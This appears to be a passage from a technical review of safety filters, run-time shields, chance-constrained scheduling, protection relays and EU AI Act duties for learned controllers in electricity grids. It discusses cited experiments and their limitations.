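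The filter also has to finish its calculation within each time step, which was 20 milliseconds in the simulation. Calculations took at most 15 milliseconds on average, but the slowest took 87, during the most nonlinear part of a disturbance. An operator would need a rule for what the equipment does when a result is late, such as holding the previous command.

Albustami and colleagues also tried to prove safety for all disturbances of a given kind by calculating a region that contains every possible trajectory. They succeeded for load increases of 2% with a forecast uncertainty of 1%, which are mild disturbances that require little intervention from a filter. In these cases, frequency on the 39-bus system stayed at least 0.4 Hz from its limit. They could not certify the severe tests, and a trial on a 140-bus network did not finish in a practical amount of time.

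*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists this lack of a feasible action among the open problems of barrier filters. Another is deadlock, in which the filter keeps the system safe but prevents it from completing its task.

### A run-time shield for grid operation

Some grid actions are discrete, such as switching a line off, so a filter cannot adjust them by a few megawatts. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes an April 2026 test of a shield that accepts or rejects whole actions. At each step, the policy either did nothing or disconnected one line. The shield simulated the next step and rejected the action if any line would carry more than 98% of its rating. The paper's main text describes a search for the closest safe action, but according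 to its appendix, the shield replaced a rejected action with doing nothing.

Malik trained the controllers on a 14-bus network and then forced a line outage in each of 20 test runs of at most 200 steps. The hierarchical policy chose among abstract switching goals, while the single policy chose grid actions directly.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Rejected actions per run |
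|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Single policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the single policy's survival time, but the average peak loading was still 114%. The shield therefore did not enforce the limit, although Malik describes safety as a run-time invariant that holds regardless of the policy. A likely reason is that the fallback is to do nothing, which does not relieve a line that may already be overloaded after an outage.

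The hierarchical policy did much better, but the shield rejected only one of its actions in every four runs, so the improvement was probably due mostly to the policy. An outage test of the hierarchical policy without the shield would have settled the question, but Malik does not report one.

All four versions, including the single policy without a shield, survived the full 200 steps on a much larger network not used in training. That policy's average peak loading was 88%, compared with 87% for the full design and 91% for random actions with the shield. This test was too easy to show whether the shield is necessary.

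### An ensemble of filters with a tested probability

A filter can itself be learned. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) trained neural networks to estimate how close a system would come to failure if a backup policy took over. If the estimate for the next state is positive, the original controller continues. Otherwise the backup policy, which is also learned, takes control.

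The estimate may be too optimistic, so the researchers applied a conformal correction. They ran the backup policy from 10,000 recorded states, measured how much each network had overestimated safety, and subtracted a high quantile q of these errors from that network's later estimates. With five networks, the original controller continues if at least one corrected estimate is positive. Otherwise, the backup policy with the highest corrected estimate takes over.

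The experiments tested the filters on a simulated car overtaking another on a road with oncoming traffic, not on a power system. The original controller ignored other vehicles and failed in 46% of 50 trials. With a single network as the filter, the failure rate ranged from 2% to 22%, depending on the network, and averaged 8%. The ensemble's failure rate was 4%, and using it did not require knowing in advance which network was best.

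The network with the largest correction had the 22% failure rate. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the wide margin caused the backup policy to take over too early, in states that were rare in its training data. A wider margin can therefore make a system less safe if the backup policy works well only near the limit.

The conformal correction also changes when the backup policy takes over, so the system visits different states from those in the calibration data. The researchers deal with this by fixing the complete controller and then running N fresh trajectories, of which k fail. They describe the probability that a new trajectory will be safe with the distribution

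Beta(N − k, k + 1).

This follows from ranking the trajectories by how close each came to failure, starting with the worst. The k failures come first, so the next trajectory was safe. If the trajectories are independent, then over repeated samples the share of all possible trajectories that stay further from failure than this one follows the Beta distribution above. Those trajectories are all safe, so the true probability of safety is at least this share.

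For two failures in 50 trajectories, the distribution has a mean of 94% and a 5th percentile of 88%, so an operator could claim with 95% confidence that at least 88% of trajectories are safe. This bound is the same as the exact binomial bound, and with no failures it gives the earlier 3/n rule. The method therefore needs as many trials as any other test, and they must come from real operating conditions.

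### A chance constraint on manual reserves

The same two-layer idea works in scheduling. An ordinary chance constraint places no limit on what happens in the worst 5% of cases, even though a grid operator would intervene in them. *Unifying Chance-Constrained and Robust Optimal Power Flow for Resilient Network Operations* (Porras, Roald and colleagues, 2023) limits how often the operator has to intervene and requires that the intervention always work.

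As in the model of Bienstock and colleagues, each generator automatically covers a fixed share β_n of the total forecast error Ω. If this is not enough, the operator adds a manual adjustment α_n, so the generator's output changes by

−β_n·Ω + α_n.

The probability that all manual adjustments are zero must be at least 1 − ε. With the adjustments included, every generator and line must stay within its limits in every listed scenario. The plan must also include advance purchases of the reserve capacity for the adjustments.

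In a small example, demand is 80 MW and the forecast wind output is 20 MW. The actual output may be 20 MW higher, 10 MW higher or 20 MW lower, each with a probability of one third. A plan made under an ordinary chance constraint that permits a violation in one of the three cases costs €95, but it includes no upward reserve, so the operator cannot make up the shortfall if there is no wind. A plan that covers all three cases with automatic reserves alone costs €137.50. The combined plan costs €123 and includes 20 MW of reserve that the operator can activate manually if there is no wind.

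Porras and colleagues then made plans for two larger networks using 1,000 sampled wind scenarios, with ε = 5%, and tested the plans on 100,000 new scenarios. A scenario counts as insecure if neither kind of reserve can keep the system within its limits.

| Network | Plan | Manual action needed | Insecure | Cost, thousand € |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | All scenarios, automatic only | 0.16% | 0.28% | 73.7 |
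| 118 buses | Ordinary chance constraint | 0.17% | 5.71% | 53.0 |
| 118 buses | Combined | 5.41% | 0.29% | 60.2 |
| 300 buses | All scenarios, automatic only | 0.21% | 0.56% | 242.7 |
| 300 buses | Ordinary chance constraint | 0.39% | 5.75% | 238.5 |
| 300 buses | Combined | 5.03% | 0.54% | 239.6 |

On both networks, the combined plan was about as secure as the one that relied on automatic reserves in every scenario. It was 18% cheaper on the first network but only 1.3% cheaper on the second, where more generators could provide reserve. Porras and colleagues chose the first network as a hard case, with only six such generators, all either very cheap or very expensive to run.

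The guarantee covers the 1,000 listed scenarios, not the new ones. An insecure rate of 0.29% per five-minute interval would mean about 300 insecure intervals a year. The wind errors in the test were normally distributed, so results could be worse on a real grid whose wind errors have heavier tails. The ordinary chance constraint would do somewhat better in practice, because the test let the operator use only reserve bought in advance.

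The combined plan took 55 minutes to compute on the smaller network, compared with 14 seconds for the ordinary chance constraint. On the larger network, the computation did not finish within ten hours. A faster approximation took about three minutes on that network and cost 0.5% more.

### Relays, interlocks and functional safety

Relays and plant interlocks form the outermost layer. They measure current, voltage, pressure or temperature themselves and act at a fixed threshold, whatever the controller commands. A relay might disconnect the 100 MW line if the flow stays above 120 MW for several minutes. This protects the conductor but shifts the line's power to neighbouring lines. Protecting equipment can therefore make a blackout worse, as the disconnection of generators did in Spain in 2025.

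IEC 61508, the basic international standard for safety functions that rely on electrical or electronic equipment, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that has to act at most once a year, SIL 2 means that it fails 0.1% to 1% of the times it is needed. If the other layers let one dangerous overload through each year and the relay fails 0.5% of the time, an overload gets past the relay about once in 200 years.

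Functions that act more often must instead meet a limit on dangerous failures per hour. For SIL 2, the limit is between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million hours. The wind farms' automatic cut at 98 MW may act more than 5,000 times a year, so it would be in this category.

The standard treats two causes of failure differently. Random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay contact, occur at unpredictable times, but engineers can estimate their rate from records. A second relay helps unless both fail from a common cause. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or software. They occur whenever the triggering conditions arise, and a second copy of the same software fails in the same way. For systematic failures, the standard requires a disciplined development process rather than a failure rate, with more demanding reviews and tests at higher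 levels.

A trained policy's mistakes are systematic in this sense, because the same situation always produces the same wrong action, and only the situations occur at random. A 0.1% violation probability from a chance constraint therefore describes uncertainty in the weather and the forecast, and an engineer cannot use it as the software's failure rate. The 2010 edition of the standard also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above.

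Designers usually avoid this problem by treating the learned controller as ordinary control equipment and assigning the safety function to separate protection. The standard then prohibits them from assuming fewer than one dangerous controller failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, however good the test results are. The protection has to provide the rest of the required safety. Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the controller and the protection fail independently, which they do not if both use the same voltage sensor.

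### The EU AI Act

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classifies AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. It defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. A learned safety filter would probably qualify as a safety component. A learned controller behind independent protection is a less clear case, because its failure may only cost money. A conventional relay with fixed, hand-written rules is not an AI system under the Act.

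The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, and design the system to record events automatically. The provider must also test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and suited to its purpose. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so the provider has to choose and justify ε. People must be able to oversee the system and stop it. The Act also requires the system to be robust to errors and faults, which providers may achieve through measures such as backup and fail-safe plans.

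Providers of these supply systems assess their own compliance, without an outside body. Companies that use the systems must assign competent people to supervise them and must keep the logs for at least six months. If a system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report the disruption within two days of learning of it.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same law sets a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety rules, such as machinery.

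### Weak points of layered designs

Errors in a filter's model can make its corrections wrong. In the earlier example, the filter raised the charging command to 13.25 MW because it assumed that each megawatt of charging would reduce the flow by 0.8 MW. If the true reduction is 0.6 MW, the expected flow is 94.1 MW instead of 91.4 MW, and it reaches 98 MW in 16% of intervals instead of 5%. A second filter with the same model would approve the same command. The automatic cut at 98 MW still works because it responds to the measured flow.

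The fallback may be unavailable when the filter needs it. A full battery cannot charge, and in Great Britain in 2019 the fast reserves delivered less than their providers had promised. An operator can test the fallback regularly and set the margin based on the result. For example, if the wind farms stop responding to the signal, the controller could return to a margin of 17.1 MW below the full rating and plan at most 82.9 MW.

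A fallback can also be safe for one limit and unsafe for another. Cutting 50 MW of wind protects the line but lowers the frequency of the whole system. If a storm triggers the same cut on 40 lines at once, the grid loses 2,000 MW. Planners have to include such simultaneous cuts in the contingency list when they size frequency reserves.

Frequent intervention can make the learned policy useless. If the policy proposes too little charging in every interval, for example, the filter determines every command. The closest safe action may also be expensive, because the filter doesn't account for later intervals or other ways to relieve the line. Designers can train the policy with the filter in place so that it learns which actions the filter will change. But the policy may then depend on the filter and propose dangerous actions when the filter is off.

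The number of interventions, like the number of violations, is a useful warning. At a 5% target, an operator of a fully loaded line would notice a doubled rate within a day or two, but a normal count is weaker evidence about rare, very large errors.
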